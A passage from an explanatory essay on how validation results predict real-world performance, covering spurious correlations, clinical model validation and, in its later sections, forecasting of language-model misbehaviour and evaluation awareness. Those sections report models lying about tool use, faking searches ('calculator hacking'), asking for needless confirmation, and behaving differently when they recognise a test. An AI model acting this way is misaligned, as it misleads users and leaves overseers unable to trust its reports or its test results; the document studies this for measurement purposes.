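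The relation can also reverse, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with features irrelevant to the answer, can be enough to cause this. Training on more data does not fix the problem and may make it worse.

A correlation can hold across a whole dataset but reverse within part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality, using four collections of images, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 over the whole fifth collection, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of its images.

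An invented example shows how both can be true. Model A has a validation accuracy of 90% and model B has 95%. On 77% of the new images, A gets 80% right and B gets 78%. On the other 23%, A gets 50% right and B gets 80%. B is more accurate overall, at about 78% to A's 73%, though it is less accurate on the larger group. A hospital where almost all patients resembled that group would be better off with A.

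Salaudeen and colleagues found the 55,000 images by searching for a set with as negative a correlation as possible. The reversal remained when they tested the images on models that had not been used in the search, which suggests that it was not merely due to chance. It also remained, though weaker, when the models used for the search and the test had different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

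These subsets varied greatly in size. In a set of sketches of everyday objects, the largest with a clearly negative correlation contained 250 of 3,929 images. It is often unclear what the images in a subset have in common, so a hospital can't easily tell whether its patients resemble them. On the X-rays, the models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs. The preprint concluded that the positive correlation often results from pooling unlike examples, while the published abstract says only that it can. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because nobody knows how often a real deployment resembles one of these subsets.

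### Estimating accuracy without labels

If accuracy follows a line, developers may be able to locate it without labelling any new data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that the rate at which two neural networks give the same answer often follows a line too. Where accuracy follows a line closely, the line for agreement has almost the same slope and intercept. Agreement requires no correct answers, so developers can estimate a filter's accuracy on April's mail as follows:

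1. They measure how often pairs of filters agree on March's mail and on April's.
2. They fit a line to these rates, on the same stretched scale.
3. They use this line to convert the filter's March accuracy into an April estimate.

If one pair's agreement falls from 90% to 80% and another's from 95% to 88%, the line is the same as in the earlier example. A filter with 98% accuracy in March then has an estimated accuracy of 94% in April.

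The paper also reports that when accuracy follows a line only loosely, agreement does too. Developers can therefore use scattered agreement rates as a warning, without needing labels. But the method assumes that filters which make more mistakes in April will also disagree more, and this assumption fails if they all make the same new mistake.

Suppose every filter has learned to accept messages that use the company's invoice template, and in April spammers copy the template, so that spam using it makes up a fifth of all mail. The filters still agree with one another, so the estimate for a filter with 98% accuracy in March stays near 98%, while its true accuracy falls to about 78%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) also finds that estimates based on agreement were systematically too high in experiments with shortcuts.

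Agreement rates, like any other evidence from unlabelled data, cannot show whether two filters that agree are both right or both wrong. The estimate is useful for deciding which months or offices to examine first, but developers need some labels to find out whether its assumption holds. In the template example, labelling 400 randomly chosen April emails would be enough, because the measured accuracy would be within 6.8 points of the true value, which would rule out an accuracy of 98%.

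## Other hospitals and later years: measured changes in performance

Measuring how well a validation score predicts performance in a new place or period requires correct answers for cases from that place or period. Hospitals often have them, because their records eventually show which patients died, returned or developed a complication. Medical researchers have therefore compared models on familiar and unfamiliar data more often than researchers in most other fields.

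### Internal and external validation

What clinicians call internal validation tests a model on patients from the population used to build it. The simplest example is a random split of one hospital's records. Internal validation can reveal overfitting. External validation uses a new set of patients to test whether the model's performance carries over to one particular new setting. Van Calster and colleagues divide it into temporal validation, usually on patients from the same place at another time, and geographic validation, on patients from another place.

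Most of these studies report the AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Fewer report calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 20% risk of death for each of 100 patients and about 20 of them die, it is well calibrated for those patients.

### Intensive-care models at new hospitals

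Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict whether intensive-care patients would soon deteriorate, for example by dying or developing sepsis. Only 84 of them included a test at a hospital that had contributed no data to the model. The share of studies with such a test rose from 7% in 2018 to 24% in 2022.

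On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model that scored 0.85 internally would fall to about 0.81, losing roughly a tenth of its advantage over guessing. Individual results varied far more than chance would explain. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The largest loss was 0.391 and the largest gain 0.140. Rockenschaub and colleagues calculated the average with a method that gives extreme results little weight, so the worst failures hardly affect it.

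Of the 84 studies, 70 used one or both of two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used no other data. MIMIC covers a single hospital. The average loss in performance therefore mainly describes models trained or tested on these databases, and it may be different for a hospital in Germany or India.

The AUROC can also understate a loss in performance. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, the entries' AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the predictions' usefulness, based on whether they came in time. By that measure, the entries did worse at the new hospital than a system that made no predictions. Rockenschaub and colleagues could not average such measures across studies because too few studies reported them.

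A single external test can also give an incomplete picture. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists one intensive-care model with an AUROC of 0.799 on internal data, 0.763 on one external dataset and 0.676 on another. Researchers who had tested it only on the first external dataset would have concluded that it generalised well.

### Why one successful test is not enough

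Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is truly validated, because patients and measurement practices vary between places and over time. Even good results from dozens of hospitals would not guarantee good results at the next one. They still want more validation studies, but to measure how much performance varies rather than to declare a model valid.

One study tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new data, or 0.68 after adjusting for differences in patient characteristics. About a third of the drop therefore arose because the new patients were more like one another than the development patients were. The new patients came from clinical trials, which often admit a narrower range of people than ordinary practice does.

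A model's AUROC can fall from one hospital to another even if its predicted risks are correct at both. Suppose a model predicts every patient's risk exactly. At one hospital, half the patients have a 5% risk and half have a 45% risk, and the model's AUROC is 0.77. At another, half have a 20% risk and half have a 30% risk, and its AUROC is 0.57. A quarter of the patients fall ill at each hospital, but those at the second are harder to rank because their risks are closer together.

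Differences in measurement can matter just as much. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians who reported high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and they disagreed about what counted. The labels treated as correct answers also vary. When seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, they all agreed on only 52. Van Calster and colleagues add that a model can perform worse at a new hospital that measures more carefully, because it learned from less careful measurements.

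The clearest evidence that performance varies between places comes from a model that predicts whether a hospital patient with COVID-19 will die. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The table gives the average result and the 95% prediction interval, the range in which the result for a new group of patients would be expected to fall.

| Measure | Ideal value | Average over the groups | Range to expect in a new group |
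|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Actual deaths divided by predicted deaths | 1 | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

For every 100 deaths the model predicts, a new hospital might have anywhere from 23 to 189. The calibration slope of 0.50 means the predictions were too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

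For someone at a new hospital, the relevant sample size is closer to the 24 groups than to the total number of patients, as with the 100 volunteers and their emails. The prediction interval also assumes that the new hospital resembles a random draw from the kind of hospitals in the study. Hospitals that collect and share good data may not be typical, so the true range could be wider.

The claim that no model is ever fully validated is partly true by definition, because no finite set of tests can cover every future hospital. The intervals for the COVID-19 model show that it also matters in practice. A hospital that knew only the average AUROC of 0.77 could not tell whether the model would predict too many deaths or too few.

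### Why calibration usually fails before ranking

EuroSCORE predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011.

| | Start of the period | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk of death | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
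| Predicted deaths for every 100 actual deaths | 137 | 271 |

The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, so EuroSCORE still ranked patients by risk about as well as before. But by the end it predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred. Patients had become older and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their predicted risk. Anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had also improved, which may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

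Researchers used data from 2003 to build models that predicted kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. They tried several methods, including logistic regression and neural networks, and tracked the models' performance until 2012. The AUROC stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the injury became less common.

The structure of a typical risk model helps to explain this pattern. Logistic regression, for example, calculates a patient's risk p from characteristics x₁ to xₖ, such as age and blood pressure:

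log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ

The number a sets the baseline risk, and each b measures how much a characteristic matters. If care improves equally for everyone, a falls and the b's stay the same. Suppose the odds of death, p/(1 − p), halve for all patients. Three patients with predicted risks of 5%, 10% and 20% then have true risks of about 2.6%, 5.3% and 11.1%. Each prediction is roughly twice the true risk, but the patients are still in the right order. A change can put patients in the wrong order only if it affects some more than others.

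Austin, van Klaveren and colleagues (2017) measured these two kinds of change separately in *Validation of prediction models*. They studied 14,857 patients with heart failure at 90 hospitals in Ontario, in two periods about five years apart. For a patient with the same characteristics, the risk of dying within a year ranged from 16.8% to 29.0% across 95% of the hospitals. The odds of death were also 11% lower in the later period. The effects of the characteristics hardly varied, although Austin and colleagues caution that some of their tests may have been too weak to detect differences. A model that gave this patient the same risk, about 22%, at every hospital would overestimate the risk at some and underestimate it at others, even if it ranked patients within each hospital well.

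Poor calibration matters most when doctors use a risk threshold to make decisions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of offering a biopsy to men with at least a 10% risk of high-grade prostate cancer. If the model overestimates risk, many men will have an unnecessary biopsy, even if the model ranks them well by risk.

Researchers check calibration less often than ranking. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies, of which 83% reported the AUROC and 43% reported calibration. This may be partly because checking calibration takes a lot of data. Rules of thumb set the minimum at 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group, usually those who have the event. At EuroSCORE's final death rate of 2.8%, that means about 3,600 to 7,100 operations.

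Models that official guidelines recommend have the same weakness. Kastrati, Alexandri and colleagues (2026), in *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison*, tested an American, a European and a British model of ten-year cardiovascular disease risk on data from UK Biobank, a long-term study of people in the United Kingdom. All three tended to overestimate the risk, particularly for older people. Their AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.75 for women and 0.68 to 0.69 for men. The American model, PREVENT, had scored 0.79 for women and 0.76 for men in its developers' validation data, where its calibration slope was close to 1.

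### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems makes the software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

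Much of the gap seems to have come from a change in what counted as a correct answer. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little use to hospitals, though he did not think its analysis was wrong. A larger validation set with the same billing codes would have given Epic a more precise estimate of performance, but still under that definition.

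The model's performance also varied between hospitals when one team tested it at nine of them, with AUROCs ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

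*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the external tests of this model and several others that Epic sells.

| What the model predicts | AUROC from Epic | Average external AUROC | Lowest and highest external results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
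| Death (the end-of-life index) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

The deterioration model kept its average score, but it could still score lower at an individual hospital. Its lowest result, 0.63, came from a study of 500 patients with COVID-19. The large drop for the end-of-life index is partly due to the choice of patients. Two of its three external tests included only people with cancer, who are probably more alike than patients in general. In the third, which covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over, the index scored 0.82.

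Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and it has performed better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems after the new version went into use. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same 227,091 visits.

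This improvement does not show that the new version works at unfamiliar hospitals, because each health system had first adjusted the model using its own past patients. The study is therefore closer to a temporal validation than a geographic one. Wong and colleagues note that they cannot say how the model would have performed without this adjustment. They also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

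Even after the adjustment, the same alert threshold caught different shares of sepsis cases at different health systems. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to set its threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. At these thresholds, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert went on to develop sepsis, depending on the health system.

The result also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. The model updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each hospital visit once, the AUROC was at least 0.82 everywhere. When they tested whether each score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.86, and only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were correct. The second figures are more relevant to nurses who receive repeated alerts.

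### Models that did as well elsewhere

Some reviews have found little or no loss of performance. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), which covers a disorder that causes severe facial pain, reports an average AUROC of 0.81 in internal tests and 0.83 in external ones. *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for diabetic kidney disease* (2025) reports averages of 0.839 in internal tests and 0.830 in external ones.

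These averages come from different sets of models, however. The facial-pain review had five studies with internal tests and two others with external tests. In the diabetes review, 25 studies contributed to the internal average and eight to the external one. If the studies with external tests had better models to begin with, the two averages could match even if every model lost accuracy on external data.

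Results for the same model in both settings are stronger evidence, and they show that a loss is common but not inevitable. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (Bravo-Gonzalez, Dominguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes three such models for a cancer of the eye. Their AUROCs went from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.88 to 0.88, and from 0.849 to 0.861. Yan and colleagues list two models of bleeding during surgery whose scores rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.70 and from 0.82 to 0.85, while a third model's score fell from 0.85 to 0.63.

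A model can have a higher AUROC at a new hospital without working better there. The perfect model in the earlier example would score 0.57 at the hospital with similar patients and 0.77 at the one with varied patients, although its predictions were equally correct at both. Rockenschaub and colleagues suspect that differences of this kind explain the large gains in intensive care. They recommend also training a model on the new hospital's data alone, to show roughly how high a score is possible there.

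### What selective reporting does to the averages

Part of the measured loss may come from inflated original results rather than from the change of hospital. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) collected 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. Researchers often call a model "good" or "excellent" if it passes 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. White and colleagues found far more values just above these thresholds, and fewer just below them, than a smooth distribution would produce. They conclude that some researchers reanalyse their data, or choose among several models, to get a result above a threshold. The pattern also appeared in a journal whose editors welcome negative results, so editors' preferences alone probably don't explain it.

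Scores selected for being high tend to fall when researchers measure them again. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and their measured values vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.04. About 106 of them will score above 0.80, with an average of 0.82. If researchers publish only these, the average will fall back to 0.75 on a second test. This loss of 0.07 is almost twice the average loss in intensive care, and it occurs without any change in the patients.

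The choice of which models to test again has a similar effect. In *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, a review of 486 models, none of those with an AUROC below 0.7 had an external test. Most models never get an external test. *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* (2026) covers 110 models, of which 109 had only internal tests. The remaining model scored 0.590 and 0.523 in two new groups of patients, but one model's results don't show how the others would have done.

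Other kinds of selection make the loss look smaller. Researchers may not publish a disappointing external test, or may try several outside datasets and report only the best result. In every external test covered by the review of cardiovascular models, the team that built the model also ran the test and reported both in the same paper. Van Calster and colleagues object to journals requiring external validation in every paper on a new model, because the requirement encourages authors to report results from one favourable setting.

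Nobody knows how far these effects cancel out, so subtracting the average intensive care loss of 0.037 from another model's internal score would not reliably correct it. For a single model, researchers can separate luck from the effect of a new hospital by also testing it on fresh patients from the original hospital. If a model that first scored 0.82 gets 0.75 on those patients and 0.74 at the new hospital, most of the loss came from an inflated first score.

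## Language models: test prompts and real traffic

People use the same general-purpose language model to fix code, draft letters, do homework and ask about their health. Its developer therefore has to decide which future use a validation set should represent before asking whether it does. A hospital testing a sepsis model already knows which patients the model is for.

### No fixed deployment distribution

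At any moment, a language model in use has a distribution of inputs, which its developer can sample by picking yesterday's conversations at random. But the result depends on the day and on the product. People who chat with ChatGPT, programmers who use the coding tool Codex, and companies that build products on the same model send it different requests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why the mix also changes over time, including new applications, new tools, world events and the seasons. A release can change the mix too, because people may bring new tasks to a more capable model.

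The error rate of such a model is therefore always specific to the traffic it was measured on. Even a ranking of models can depend on the tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites an analysis of six benchmarks for AI agents in which correlations between the benchmarks' rankings ranged from 0.32 to 0.85.

A benchmark can also measure something other than what users want. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering, and concludes that benchmark success is often a weak proxy for outcomes such as learning. Failures may be more likely to be documented than successes, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

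### Prompts chosen to cause failures

Many safety tests consist of prompts that people wrote, or picked from real conversations, because they expected a model to answer them badly. This is debug testing, so the share of prompts that cause a failure does not estimate the failure rate in real use.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* measures how far test prompts are from ordinary use by comparing two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats. On a scale based on shared words, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A neural network's measure of similarity gave almost the same figures.

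The comparison covers only ordinary use. Real traffic also contains deliberate attacks, and the test prompts may resemble those closely, as their designers intended. This is hard to check because there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks.

Even a perfect score on the test prompts sets no limit on the failure rate in use without an assumption that connects those prompts to real traffic. The model may fail on requests that the test's designers did not think of.

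A test can also count prompts when a claim about use needs the rate per answer, since users receive answers. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave an answer that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. It sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers met that criterion, so the rate per answer can't be calculated from the published figures.

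### Replaying past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to make the test prompts a sample of use. Their method, deployment simulation, works like a random audit of a model that nobody has released yet:

1. They pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. They discard the old model's reply and have the new model write one.
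3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. They fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model grade the replies. The share of replies with that misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After the release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex and other companies' products. They say their results best represent this filtered traffic.

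The main test was GPT-5.4, for which the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using a tool. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so those rates could not have influenced the forecasts. The tests on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

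### Forecasts and observed rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real messages chosen because earlier models had answered them badly. The other assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous release.

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. The challenging prompts covered nine kinds of misbehaviour over three releases, for a total of 27 changes. In 13 of these, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the challenging prompts got it right in seven (54%). When the kinds of misbehaviour that the challenging prompts did not cover are included, the simulation got the direction right for 84% of the large changes.

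Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the prompts on that topic, so the method predicted no change while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. Restricting the comparison to large changes also favors the simulation, and nobody knows before a release which changes will be large. Over all 27 changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

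The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
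| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are 100 times as common as others, and any method that reflects this difference will get a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the prediction.

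Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than the previous release's rates, but the results did not support it. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but had no overall advantage on their scoring rule, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 kinds where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. When a rate changes little, the previous release's rate is hard to improve on as a forecast, because it comes from real traffic and contains no simulation error.

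The simulation's rates were closer to the real rates than the challenging prompts' estimates were for six of nine kinds of misbehaviour (p = 0.047). This result is tentative because Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the real rates. The correction made the challenging prompts look better.

The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real success, with calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found in retrospect that their audit would have caught it before release. But this is only one case, and a fairly common behaviour, so it is little evidence of how many others the audit would catch. Because the audit relies on a sample, it also misses rare failures, and OpenAI does not expect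 the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Why the largest forecast error occurred

Calculator hacking also had the largest forecasting error. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error could have arisen because people sent GPT-5.4 different messages from those they had sent GPT-5.2, or because the simulation handled the same messages differently from the real product.

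Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, once they had some. Let r be the rate in real use, s the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and f the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations. Then

r / f = (r / s) · (s / f)

The model is the same throughout r/s and s/f. Any difference in r/s comes from the simulated environment, since the traffic is also the same. In s/f, the environment is the same, so any difference comes from the change in traffic.

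The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changed traffic can therefore account for at most a factor of about 2.5 in the calculator error, and the environment for at least a factor of eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since fixed this.

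This result is encouraging for testing new models on old inputs, but it covers only successive versions of one chat product, released a few months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against taking it as evidence that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly. The two factors can also partly cancel out, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the simulation was realistic.

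Reproducing the environment is much harder for agents, which may make hundreds of calls to tools such as file systems and websites. The right response to each call depends on the state of the outside world, and letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had worked with Codex. They gave a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it which was real. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the imitator received the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

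According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations before release, with stand-ins for any tools that could change a customer's records. These tests catch faulty tool calls, but they don't cover the bank's own systems, their delays or the agents' lasting effects. Nubank therefore also bases its release decisions on live results.

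### WildChat as a stale sample

Outside researchers cannot sample OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested whether WildChat, an old public dataset, could replace it. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

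The forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent traffic. They were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, a little more than chance would explain. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the average error was less than a factor of three, which is surprisingly good for forecasts based on conversations at least a year and a half older than the models.

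The comparison does not isolate the effect of age, because people who volunteer their chats for publication probably differ from other users. WildChat also consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may be less useful for another company's products. It contains only plain chat, so it provides no evidence about agents.

Graders may also need information that outsiders lack. To judge whether a model is being deceptive, OpenAI's graders read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which the company does not publish in full. Without the chain of thought, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though a gap this size could be due to chance.

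### Tests that a model can recognise

Test prompts can differ from real traffic in ways that a model can detect. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" both for a model's ability to detect that it is being tested and for statements to that effect in its output.

Williams and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use by giving it complete transcripts of its own work, in a fresh session, and asking which kind each was. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

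These figures imply a total variation distance of at least 0.93 between the tests and real traffic, so the bound based on that distance allows almost any failure rate in use. But the difference, like the date of an email, matters only if the model's behaviour depends on it.

Replayed conversations are much harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, about the same as for real traffic. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations here. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it may recognise the replay from the older model's style.

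Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, found that this style persists. They had models from three companies judge conversations written by one another, and all of them rated conversations with one Claude model as the most like real use. Differences between the models that wrote the conversations explained about 11% of the variation in the ratings. The effect remained when they regenerated the last reply or the last nine messages. They recommend taking real conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested, as OpenAI did.

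Li and colleagues asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real use in a more varied set of 746 transcripts, and measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of three companies' model families. The results depend on the question asked, since one that works well for one model can work badly for another. They also depend on the models answering honestly.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

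A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Researchers have tested whether recognition affects behaviour by changing what a prompt implies about its purpose and by altering the model's internal activity.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 freely available models 200 harmful requests, with and without added statements about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real. If the models simply behaved better when tested, telling them that the situation was real should have made them less careful. The statements may have made them more cautious in some other way, such as by drawing attention to the stakes.

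The effects also varied between models. Compliance changed significantly in 21 of 140 combinations of a model and a statement. One model complied 30 percentage points more often when told that the situation was hypothetical. Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts twice, and the results differed by only about 0.1 points on average, so noise in the procedure does not explain changes of this size.

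Experiments that change a model's internal activity give stronger evidence of cause and effect, but the effects do not always go in the same direction. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes tests that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less often and misbehave more. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a similar finding that removing a model's reasoning about being tested can increase covert actions.

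Nayan and colleagues found the opposite in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing its internal activity towards "test" made harmful requests succeed more often, and pushing it towards "real use" made them succeed less often, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Random pushes of the same size had no such effect. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful prompts if there seem to be no real consequences, which could explain this result.

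Developers therefore cannot correct a test score by assuming that recognising a test always makes a model look safer, nor can they summarise recognition in one number. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of recognition across up to 37 models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. The models that were best at telling tests from real use tended to be the least affected by statements about the situation (correlation −0.79). Some models that seemed to recognise tests had mostly recognised the tests' format. When real requests were written like a benchmark and test requests were written casually, one model's AUROC fell from 0.68 to 0.51. None of these models had more than 32 billion parameters, so leading models may behave differently.

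A model's remarks about being tested are a poor guide to what it has detected, so a low count of them is weak evidence that it has mistaken a test for real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open models and found an internal signal in each that distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the signal hardly predicted which answers did, with correlations below 0.19.

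The remarks also differ in meaning. On one set of safety prompts, the model Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned that the user was testing its abilities and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case, and recommends that developers report the different kinds of remark separately instead of adding them up.

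### Suspicious surroundings and suspicious tasks

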